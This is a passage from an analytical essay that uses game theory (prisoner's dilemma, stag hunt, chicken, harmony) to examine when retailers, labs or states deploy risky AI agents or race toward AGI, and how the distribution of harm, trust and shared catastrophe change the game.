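The lone-deployer gain of $210,000 in the retailers' worksheet has to be split. It included $150,000 saved on approvals, and a shop may keep part of that saving even when its competitor also uses agents. The part that any deployer keeps is v, the value of autonomy. From here on, g is only the extra gain from being the sole deployer.

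A shop that deploys alone gets v and g and bears its own-borne harm, a. A shop that restrains alone loses l and suffers the imposed harm, e. If both deploy, each gets v, bears a and suffers e, and since neither has a lead, g and l drop out:

- R = 0
- T = v + g − a
- S = −l − e
- P = v − a − e

The formulas are shorter if we write n for a − v, the net harm a shop does to itself by using agents, ignoring any effect on its position against its rival. If agents do $140,000 of damage to the shop and it keeps $50,000 of the savings, n is $90,000. If agents are worth more to the shop than the damage they do to it, n is negative. The payoffs for deploying become T = g − n and P = −n − e.

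### Two comparisons

If the rival restrains, deploying is the better choice when T > R, which means g > n. If the rival has deployed, deploying is the better choice when P > S, or −n − e > −l − e. The imposed harm e cancels, which leaves l > n.

In Clifton's terms, greed is g − n and fear is l − n. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) calls these differences the strengths of the "gamble-intending" and "risk-averting" dilemmas, and also sorts games by whether each is positive or negative.

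| Net harm to itself (n) | Greed (g − n) | Fear (l − n) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below both g and l | positive | positive | Prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if n + e is negative |
| Above g, below l | negative | positive | Stag hunt |
| Above l, below g | positive | negative | Chicken |
| Above both g and l | negative | negative | Harmony |

The first row also requires comparing joint restraint with joint deployment. The difference, R − P, equals n + e, and Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call it the value of exchange. If it is negative, agents are so useful to both shops that neither wants a deal on restraint. In the other rows, n is larger than g or l, so joint restraint beats joint deployment as long as neither g nor l is negative.

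A negative l is possible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of entering a market late: a late entrant can use the front-runner's research, knows more about what customers want and faces clearer rules. A retailer that waits a year might learn from its competitor's deleted orders at no cost to itself. If what it learns is worth more than the customers it loses in the meantime, it does better to hold back when a rival has deployed, even if deploying its own agents would do it no net harm.

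### One agent in four markets

The same agent can produce any of the four games, depending on the competitive stakes in each market. In every market, let v = 2, a = 5 and e = 1, in the shops' unit of account. Then n = 3, and joint deployment costs each shop 4.

| g | l | T | R | S | P | Ranking | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −7 | −4 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
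| 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 | −7 | −4 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | T > R > S > P | Chicken |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | R > T = S > P | Harmony |

When g and l are both 6, customers switch quickly to whichever shop is faster, so the leader gains as much as the other loses. In the stag hunt, being ahead brings in little extra profit, but a shop that falls behind can't repay its bank loan. In chicken, the lone deployer draws its new customers from elsewhere, so its rival loses little. When both numbers are 1, customers don't much care how fast a shop adds features, and each shop keeps its engineers in charge out of self-interest. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) defines harmony more strictly, requiring S to be greater than T as well, so the last row would narrowly fail to qualify.

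In the chicken market, joint restraint doesn't give the highest total payoff. It gives the two shops a total of 0, whereas a lone deployer gets 3 and its rival −2, for a total of 1. The shops would do best if one deployed and paid the other 2.5 to hold back, leaving each with 0.5. Clifton counts a game as a social dilemma only if 2R is greater than T + S, so this game doesn't qualify. In Clifton's own numbers for chicken, 2R equals T + S. In every *GT-HarmBench* scenario outside chicken, the outcome with the highest total payoff was also the best on two measures that give weight to fairness. In chicken, joint restraint often tied on total payoff with an outcome in which one side gave way.

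In the stag hunt market, the two shops do worst in total when only one of them holds back. Their payoffs then add up to −9, compared with −8 when both deploy. Outsiders may still be better off with only one shop's agents running than with both.

### How much trust the stag hunt needs

In the stag hunt market, let q again be the probability that a shop gives to its rival restraining. Restraining is then worth −7(1 − q), and deploying is worth −2q − 4(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.6, at −2.8 each, so the shop needs to be more than 60 percent sure. For any stag hunt in this model, the threshold is

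q = (l − n) / (l − g)

Askell and colleagues use the same comparison of expected values for AI companies deciding whether to develop their systems responsibly.

A shop with no idea what its rival will do would assume a 50 percent chance that the rival holds back. That is below the 60 percent needed to make restraint the better choice, so the shop would deploy. Game theorists call joint deployment the risk-dominant equilibrium in such a case.

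A larger loss for the lone restrainer raises the threshold, as in the earlier stag hunt, but more harm to the shop from its own agents lowers it. If this harm, a, rises from 5 to 6, the shop needs to be only 40 percent sure that its rival will restrain, because deploying has become less attractive whether or not the rival restrains. Imposed harm doesn't appear in the formula, so the damage a shop expects from its rival's agents doesn't affect how much trust it needs.

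### Mixing in chicken

Trust has the opposite effect in chicken. With g = 6 and l = 1, the formula gives 0.4, but now the shop restrains only if it thinks its rival is less than 40 percent likely to restrain. A shop that trusts its rival to hold back therefore deploys. Askell and colleagues qualify their advice about building trust by noting that greater trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in games of this kind, called anti-coordination games.

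The equilibrium in which both shops choose at random follows from the same number. Each restrains 40 percent of the time and deploys 60 percent, which leaves the other indifferent between its two moves. Both deploy 36 percent of the time, neither does 16 percent of the time, and exactly one does the remaining 48 percent. Each shop's expected payoff is −1.2, which is worse than its payoff from joint restraint.

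The same equilibrium can describe a large market in which shops compete in pairs and 60 percent of them use agents, without any shop choosing at random. If the harm a shop bears itself rose from 5 to 6, the proportion using agents would fall to 40 percent, and both shops would use them in only 16 percent of pairs.

### The deployer's share of the harm

Having varied the competitive stakes with the harm fixed, we now fix the stakes and vary who bears the harm. If one shop's agents do 20 units of damage in total, with v = 2 and g = 6, and the deployer bears a share s of that damage, then a = 20s and n = 20s − 2.

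Greed disappears when n reaches 6, at a share of 0.4. The share at which fear disappears depends on l. It must reach 0.6 if a lone restrainer loses 10, but only 0.2 if it loses 2.

| Share borne by the deployer | Game if l = 10 | Game if l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Stag hunt | Harmony |
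| Above 0.6 | Harmony | Harmony |

When l is 10, raising the deployer's share from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change what the shops do, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma throughout that range. Between 0.4 and 0.6, small changes matter a lot. At a share of 0.45, a shop must be 75 percent sure that its rival will restrain before it does the same, but at 0.55 it need only be 25 percent sure. When l is 2, the sensitive range is between 0.2 and 0.4, where the probability that each shop deploys falls steadily from 1 to 0.

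A law that makes deployers pay a little more may therefore seem to have no effect until it reaches one of these ranges. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market quickly, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of failure, through regulation, liability and customers' reactions. In the model, this means s is high. The AI incidents of 2026, in which outsiders bore the first costs, suggest that s is still low for some kinds of agent.

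### Harm that falls on somebody else

The damage that the deployer doesn't bear can fall on its rival or on outsiders. Neither kind of damage deters it from deploying, but the two affect the rivals' interest in a deal very differently.

If the imposed harm e in the prisoner's dilemma market rises from 1 to 100, the payoff for joint deployment falls from −4 to −103, and both shops have a far greater interest in joint restraint. Yet each shop is still 3 better off deploying, whether its rival restrains or deploys, because the harm it suffers depends only on its rival's decision.

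Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure to a partner that cheats, little advantage from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. Harm imposed on the other player adds to the shared loss, but it adds the same amount to the exposure of a player that restrains alone, and in the additive model the two effects cancel. Only harm that falls on the player causing it adds to the shared loss without adding to exposure.

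A single score for how cooperative a game is can hide this. Kitts and colleagues describe an index associated with Anatol Rapoport, which divides the value of exchange by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, (R − P)/(T − S). A higher score means a milder dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma market, the index is 0.4 when e is 1 and 0.7 when e is 11, although a shop has equal reason to deploy in both cases.

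Harm to third parties gives the rivals no reason to want a deal either. Suppose the deployer bears only 5 percent of the 20, so a is 1 and the agent gives the shop a net gain of 1. If the other 19 falls on the rival, each shop ends up with −18 when both deploy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the 19 falls on customers and payment companies instead, each shop ends up with 1 when both deploy, and the game is deadlock. Outsiders then lose 38 in total, and neither shop would sign an agreement to prevent it.

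Some harms are especially likely to fall on people outside the competing companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims. Two companies that both profit from such a system won't stop each other, so any pressure for restraint has to come from someone else, such as a court that awards damages.

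Making deployers pay for all the damage they do won't always produce restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma market with e = 1, having to compensate its rival would raise a shop's net harm, n, from 3 to 4. That is still below g and l, so both shops would deploy. Removing the competitive stakes would be enough to produce harmony. If e were 10, compensation would raise n to 13, and either remedy would work alone.

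*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure these two forces in a race between three AI labs. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If the contest for the prize is removed before the other force, it accounts for more than 90 percent of that reduction. Its share depends on which force is removed first, and averages 65 percent over the two orders.

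Gan's result supports the view that prizes can matter more than misplaced harm, but it partly reflects how Gan built the model. The 75 percent risk at full speed is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When the assumed risk is 25 percent instead, the contest's average contribution falls to 44 percent. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at an assumed speed, which meant the contest had to account for whatever the other forces could not. A retailer deciding whether to run a rented agent on a live website has no comparable prize to win.

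### The two retailers' game

The retailers' worksheet listed own-borne harm at $140,000 a year, imposed harm at $12,000 and the lone restrainer's loss at $60,000. It omitted v, the part of the $150,000 saving that a shop keeps when both use agents.

Greed is positive whatever v is, because a lone deployer collects the full $210,000 and bears $140,000 of harm. Fear depends on v. If competition forces the shops to pass most of the saving on to customers and each keeps $50,000, then n is $90,000. That is more than the $60,000 a lone restrainer loses, so the game is chicken. If each keeps $100,000, n is only $40,000 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when v is $80,000. The shops could therefore misidentify the game by misjudging prices, even if they measured the damage from their agents perfectly.

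Losses to third parties matter even more. In the worksheet, the shop's agents did $132,000 of damage a year to third parties, who recovered a third of it from the shop. The table shows the results under other rules.

| Compensation for outsiders | Own-borne harm | Each shop keeps $50,000 | Each shop keeps $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, paid by an insurer that charges all shops the same | $96,000 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
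| One third, paid by the shop | $140,000 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| All of it, paid by the shop | $228,000 | Harmony | Harmony |

The agent and the damage are the same in every row. If outsiders could recover all their losses, each shop would keep human approval whatever the other did. If an insurer pays and doesn't raise the premium of a shop that uses agents, even shops that would otherwise have played chicken face a prisoner's dilemma.

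A shop close to a boundary should try its low and high estimates as well as its best guess. If losing customers would force it to close, both middle-row cases would be prisoner's dilemmas, and the shops with full compensation could be in a stag hunt.

### Earlier maps of AI games

Several authors have used estimates of AI's benefits and dangers to work out which game rivals are playing. Most vary the likelihood or severity of a catastrophe from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but few vary who bears the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the best-known race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of 0. That model therefore treats the share of harm that falls on the responsible firm as fixed.

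Roussel and colleagues come closest to making the two comparisons above. For each state, they calculate how bad a loss of control must be, relative to the value of winning safely, before the state will pause. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give a threshold of about 1.6 if the rival is pausing and 8.9 if it is racing. If a loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, both race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

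*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, reduces the question to the probability that building superintelligence causes a catastrophe. If neither side builds it, both get a payoff of zero. A side that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe, so building alone is better than mutual restraint only if the expected gain from winning is larger than the expected loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post also argues that fear of losing the race can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true in the additive model, because l has no effect on greed. But a larger l does raise the trust that each side needs,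 and two governments that need to be 95 percent sure of each other may well behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach the same diagnosis in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the dangers of superintelligence make racing a trust dilemma. By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. It rightly lists harm to others and dominance as separate conditions, since a choice can harm others without being the best response to whatever they do. Its account of international relations is less convincing, because it presents Jervis's security dilemma as a case in which each state wants to arm whatever the others do, although Jervis also used the stag hunt.

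The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the choice between tools and agents in one respect, because a developer that ignores safety risks a setback of its own. Careless developers work faster, and the first to finish takes a large prize. The results fall into three zones. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, careless development is collectively better, and it spreads as developers imitate the more successful ones. Above 78 percent, safe development is collectively better and spreads. Between 33 and 78 percent is a "dilemma zone", where safe development would be better for all but careless development spreads.

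That zone contains two different games. Suppose that equally fast developers split the prize, a careful developer gets nothing against a careless one, and payoffs are counted per unit of time. These assumptions reproduce both of the zone's boundaries. They also imply that a developer facing a careful rival gains by being careless only while the chance of a setback is below 67 percent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent, and reassurance about the rival's intentions would not help. From 67 to 78 percent, it is a stag hunt in which carelessness spreads because it is the safer choice against an unknown rival, and reassurance could help.

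Han and colleagues also report that their results don't change when a setback spreads to the other developers. That seems to conflict with the importance of the deployer's share in the additive model. Their results probably don't change because a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the prize in their short race, so a setback that spreads can take little more from it. A retailer that keeps its engineers, by contrast, still has a business that such a setback could damage.

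Verbal descriptions leave even more room for disagreement. *GT-HarmBench* used an AI model, GPT-5.1, to decide which of six standard games could plausibly describe each of 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. The model found real strategic interaction between several parties in 604 entries, and matched those to 3.01 games each on average. Its instructions encouraged it to include every plausible match, so the average probably overstates the confusion. But when two people read 30 of the finished scenarios, which spelled out how each side ranked the four outcomes, they independently chose the same game for 26.

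## When the harm is a catastrophe that both sides share

A catastrophe can ruin both sides only once, so the harms from their agents no longer add up as they did for the two retailers. A player deciding whether to deploy has to consider how much its own decision changes the probability of catastrophe. That change may be much smaller than the total probability.

Let D be the loss to each side in a disaster, q1 the chance of disaster if one side deploys, and q2 the chance if both do. (A plain q is still a player's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain.) Leaving out every other kind of harm, the payoffs are:

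- R = 0
- T = v + g − q1D
- S = −l − q1D
- P = v − q2D

If the rival restrains, a player that deploys raises the chance of disaster from zero to q1, so greed is v + g − q1D. If the rival deploys, the chance is already q1 and the player's own deployment raises it to q2, so fear is v + l − (q2 − q1)D.

Suppose v = 2, g = l = 3 and D = 100. Before counting the risk, deploying raises a player's payoff by 5, whether the player is getting ahead of its rival or catching up. Each percentage point of added risk lowers its expected payoff by 1. The player therefore deploys if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points of risk and holds back if it adds more.

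| q1 | q2 | Added by the second deployer | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2 | 0 | −6 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −13 | −8 | Stag hunt |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 | −5 | −10 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each deployer adds 3 points, which isn't enough to deter either player. In the stag hunt, the first deployer adds 10 points and the second adds none, so neither player wants to deploy first, but each would deploy if the other did. In chicken, the first adds only 2 points and the second adds 10, so each player wants to be the only one to deploy. If each deployer added 10 points, the game would be harmony. If the two together added less than 2, it would be deadlock.

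Which game the players face depends on how much of the joint risk the first deployer adds, not just on the total. Suppose joint deployment carries an 8 percent chance of disaster and gives each player a payoff of −6. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the first deployer adds 4 of the 8 percentage points, a stag hunt if it adds all 8, and chicken if it adds only 2.

The same calculation can include harm that a player bears itself. The player then compares g with a net harm of n + q1D instead of n, and compares l with a net harm of n + (q2 − q1)D instead of n.

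### How two risks combine

If the two systems fail independently, q2 is 1 − (1 − q1)². A 3 percent risk from each makes 5.9 percent together, so the second deployer adds nearly as much risk as the first. With the payoffs above, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma when q1 is below 5 percent and a stag hunt between 5 and about 5.3 percent. Above that it is harmony, unless a single deployment is almost certain to end in disaster, in which case it is a stag hunt again.

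A second project adds no danger if the first superintelligence either takes control of the world or prevents anyone else from building another. A second copy of a flawed agent might also add no danger, if either copy alone would trigger the flaw.

In other cases, most of the danger comes from the two systems reacting to each other. If only one army uses autonomous drones, the other army's commanders might take an hour to check a report before firing back. If both armies use them, a false alarm could turn into a battle within minutes.

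When the second deployer adds no risk, the effect of a larger catastrophe depends on whether the rival might hold back. In the stag hunt above, a player must be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If D doubles to 200, it must be more than 25 percent sure, and if D is 1,000, more than 5 percent. A large enough disaster can therefore justify restraint even towards a rival that will probably deploy. But if the player is certain that its rival will deploy, D has no effect, because the player can't reduce the risk by holding back. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of these two situations the rivals are in.

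### A catastrophe that counts once

In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, as noted earlier, a second accelerating country adds nothing to the catastrophe. Let A be the payoff to the country that develops AGI first and B the payoff to the other. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. Each country then expects:

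- 0.5A + 0.5B if neither accelerates
- (1 − x)A + xB − c if it alone accelerates
- xA + (1 − x)B − c if only its rival accelerates
- 0.5A + 0.5B − c if both accelerate

Greed is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and fear is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, and a stag hunt if it is less than c.

Suppose the first country to build AGI gets 100, the second gets 20, and a country that stays slow while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of winning. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. With a shared loss of 10, both countries accelerate. With a shared loss of 40, each prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more than 16/40, or 40 percent, likely to show restraint too. The value of accelerating depends on the gap between first and second place, not on the size of the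 prize. If AGI were worth 1,000 to the winner and 920 to the loser, accelerating would still be worth 16.

Suppose that a second accelerating country adds a further loss of 20 to the first 10. A country still gains by accelerating alone, since 16 is more than 10, but it loses by following a rival, since 16 is less than 20, so the game becomes chicken. Abraham and colleagues accept that the game would change if a second accelerating country raised the risk. In their appendix, they nevertheless call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, a judgement that holds only as long as c is fixed. They argue that chicken needs odd assumptions in their model, such as a slower country being more likely to win.

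The 10 percent threshold mentioned earlier, for a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, comes from a model with much the same structure. If only one side builds superintelligence, there is a catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise, the builder gets W, the payoff for winning, and its rival gets L, the payoff for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. A lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + |D|), which is the threshold at which the game becomes a stag hunt.

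Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium at the threshold, but it is still hard to achieve there. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad. When p is 11 percent, each side has to be 90 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Each side needs to be only 44 percent sure when p is 20 percent.

Commenters on the model disputed the assumption that catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. Someone who expects the winner's values to shape the whole future might think winning is at least as good as extinction is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent or more. A leader who hopes superintelligence will greatly extend their own life may value winning more than their country does. And if the winner would treat the loser fairly well, L isn't so bad, and both sides could prefer a race to joint restraint when p is very low,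 which would make the game deadlock.

The assumption that only the first system matters may also be wrong. If the loser's system could still cause a catastrophe later, a second project would add risk, and the game would be harmony rather than a stag hunt when p is high. The model's author accepts this.

### Does racing hurt even the winner?

The researcher Katja Grace thinks people are too quick to describe competition over AI as an arms race, and compares three games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the first, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival owns, which is worth 10. A lone builder gains 9, its victim loses 10, and two builders lose 1 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

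Grace's second game is a "suicide race", in which everything is destroyed if anyone builds. A player that builds gets −11 and one that doesn't gets −10, so a player is better off not building even if its rival builds. The third game mixes the other two, with a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything. A lone builder can expect −1 and its rival −10, while two builders can expect −6 each. Grace concludes that each player should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

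With Grace's payoffs, the game depends on the chance of destruction. It is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent, a stag hunt from 45 to 90 percent, and harmony above 90 percent. At the 50 percent Grace chose as an example, a player has to be 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, so two nervous governments might well build anyway.

Tegmark calls competition to build AGI a suicide race, because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, holding back requires no sacrifice. Grace notes that almost everybody avoids eating sand, and no treaty is needed because hardly anyone wants to eat it. A government that understood AGI would destroy it would have no reason to build it, whatever its rivals did.

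People may race even when racing is bad for them, so fierce competition doesn't prove that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, even though the first city to succeed may also be the first to fall.

The comparison works well if each horse threatens only the city that lets it in. But if the rivals are districts of the same city, a district that leaves its own horse outside can still be attacked by the soldiers in its neighbour's horse. Grace's image therefore fits harm that each side brings only on itself better than it fits a shared catastrophe. When the catastrophe is shared, the case for restraint depends on persuading rivals to hold back too, or on making their AI less dangerous.

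Grace also models that second possibility, with players who can put effort into safety research instead of speed. In one example, AGI that isn't aligned with human goals has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival is putting everything into speed. A player that puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also helps the rival. Grace also assumes that the rival is more likely to make poor use of a victory, which ought to favour racing. The player's best choice is still to go as slowly as possible, because its safety work brings the rival halfway to full safety. Grace doesn't put much weight on these models and uses them mainly to show that the answer depends on details that people arguing for a race tend to skip.

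Sharing safety research can turn a stag hunt into chicken. In the stag hunt with q1 and q2 both at 10 percent, suppose a player that holds back can cut the danger from a lone rival to 4 percent by sharing its safety research. If the rival has deployed, holding back now gives −7 and following gives −8, so the player no longer wants to follow. But the payoff for deploying alone has risen from −5 to 1, so each player would now like to deploy while the other stays behind and does the safety work.

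### When falling behind is fatal too

Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint from assumptions that people usually make in order to argue for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They infer three dangers:

- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.
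- A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Only a very sudden jump in capability would bring a decisive advantage, and such a jump would leave little time to develop controls.
- Even a system under control would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

A state benefits from winning only if it gets past all three, so Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. They list Aguirre among those who think superintelligence is too dangerous to develop without international cooperation. Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman, as well as Young, with shifting the debate away from the prisoner's dilemma.

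Katzke and Futerman's example matrix gives both states 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. Read in the usual order, it gives a lone cooperator 2 and a lone defector 0, so a state would do better to cooperate whatever its rival did. The text describes a trust dilemma, so those two numbers are presumably swapped. With them corrected, a state would do better to cooperate if it thought the chance of its rival cooperating was above about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because states need less trust as joint restraint becomes more attractive relative to a race.

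That small figure depends on giving a lone cooperator 0, only slightly less than the 1 for joint defection. But Katzke and Futerman assume that the state left behind is at its rival's mercy, which should be far worse. If a lone cooperator gets −90 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state has to be about 92 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. The decisive advantage that makes a race so dangerous also makes misplaced trust dangerous, but the matrix includes only the danger of the race.

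In another example in the paper, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome equally bad. A state that cares only about survival will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. To make holding back safer, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds one to below 10 percent.

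Not everyone would count defeat and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" if the first atomic test burned up the atmosphere. In the notation above, he thought D was far larger than l. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship under a rival would be as bad as extinction would assign a much larger l, and might race at a risk Compton would have refused.

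### The argument that racing is dominant

*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing, in which racing is dominant, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma that Root starts with. The table below takes the payoffs from that case and subtracts the harm of a shared catastrophe in two ways.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
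| Both lose 2 if anyone races | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | Stag hunt |
| Both lose 3, but only if both race | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | Chicken |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for catastrophe by lowering only the payoff for joint racing, which assumes that the extra danger arises only when both countries race. If the danger were great enough to push that payoff below 0, their game would be chicken, and a country would do better to let its rival win than to race against it. But a country that sacrifices safety to get ahead surely creates some danger even if it races alone. T and S should therefore fall as well, which leads to the stag hunt.

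The best argument for racing is that if the rival is already racing, most of the risk exists whatever one does. Joining in then adds only a little risk (q2 − q1 is small) and greatly reduces the chance of being dominated (l is large). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will do so no matter what. They reply that no country is in that position, since racing gives the other side both a reason to race and evidence that restraint is hopeless.

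They also argued in 2025 that there wasn't yet a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and anyone could download many frontier models. Some of that may have changed since, but a country that wrongly concludes that its rival is committed to a race can still make that belief come true.

### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

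Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the opposite starting point. Two players are already racing to deploy AGI, and the first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, it is worth V, and a share k of that goes to the follower. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are:

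- leader: (1 − k)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: kπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading becomes the better choice once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2k)π). This threshold doesn't contain D, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

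Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, and D, the harm a catastrophe does to each player, is 1,000. A player would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than about 11. But the expected loss from catastrophe is 100, so leading has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than about 122. Somebody who cared about both players would count that loss twice and deploy only if AGI were worth more than about 233. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys even though it expects a net loss.

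If D rises to 10,000, the upper end of the region moves from 122 to 1,122, while the lower end stays at 11. Tan describes this as the suicide region growing with the danger. A larger catastrophe doesn't change when anyone deploys, but it makes more of those deployments bad bets.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the harm of a nuclear war counts against striking. With the same numbers, a successful first strike would have to be worth 122 before a state attacked, and 1,122 if war were ten times as destructive. In the AGI race, Tan argues, a player that waits can't expect the same safety, because its rival will deploy instead.

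### The outcome Tan leaves out

The result depends on that last assumption. Tan says the model treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins. A player in Tan's model can lead or follow but can't choose a future in which nobody deploys. The British officers who planned the railway in 1903 likewise left joint restraint out of their comparison.

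The game is a stag hunt once the missing outcome, in which neither side deploys, is included. If AGI is worth 50, the leader in the example gets −65 and the follower −100. If both deploy at once and each has an even chance of coming first, each can expect −82.5. If neither deploys, each gets 0. The ranking is therefore R > T > P > S. Tan analyzes the bad equilibrium of this game, where each player deploys because it is sure that the other will.

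Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier to agree on, and Tan is also right that it won't stop a player who has given up on agreement. In the example, a player holds back only if it sees at least about a 21 percent chance that its rival will too. If D is ten times as large, a 2 percent chance is enough. But if the player sees no chance that its rival will hold back, it won't hold back either, however large D is.

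This leaves the factual question of how fixed the rival's plans are, and the answer may depend on the player. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, and a leader that nobody is chasing might spend more time on it. Suppose a player drops out, and its rival uses the extra time to raise the chance of a safe AGI from 90 to 95 percent. The player that dropped out now expects a payoff of −50 instead of −100, which is better than the −65 it would get by leading. D no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a larger D gives a player a stronger reason to drop out.

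The effect reverses if each player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy first the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' chances of being safe. If a player gives its own AGI a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent, the premium is 100 when D is 1,000 and 1,000 when D is 10,000. The players who worry most about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. Both players can believe that their own AGI is safer, although they can't both be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified competing in roughly this way.

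Some people hope that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would persuade the rivals to show restraint. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads to new rules, because a higher estimate of D cancels out like any other. It might even speed up players who think they are the safer ones. This follows if the players are sure that the race will continue. If they aren't, a warning shot could do more good than Tan expects, because each side would need less trust in the other to hold back and might see that the other is frightened too.

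### Making the deployer pay, or sharing the prize

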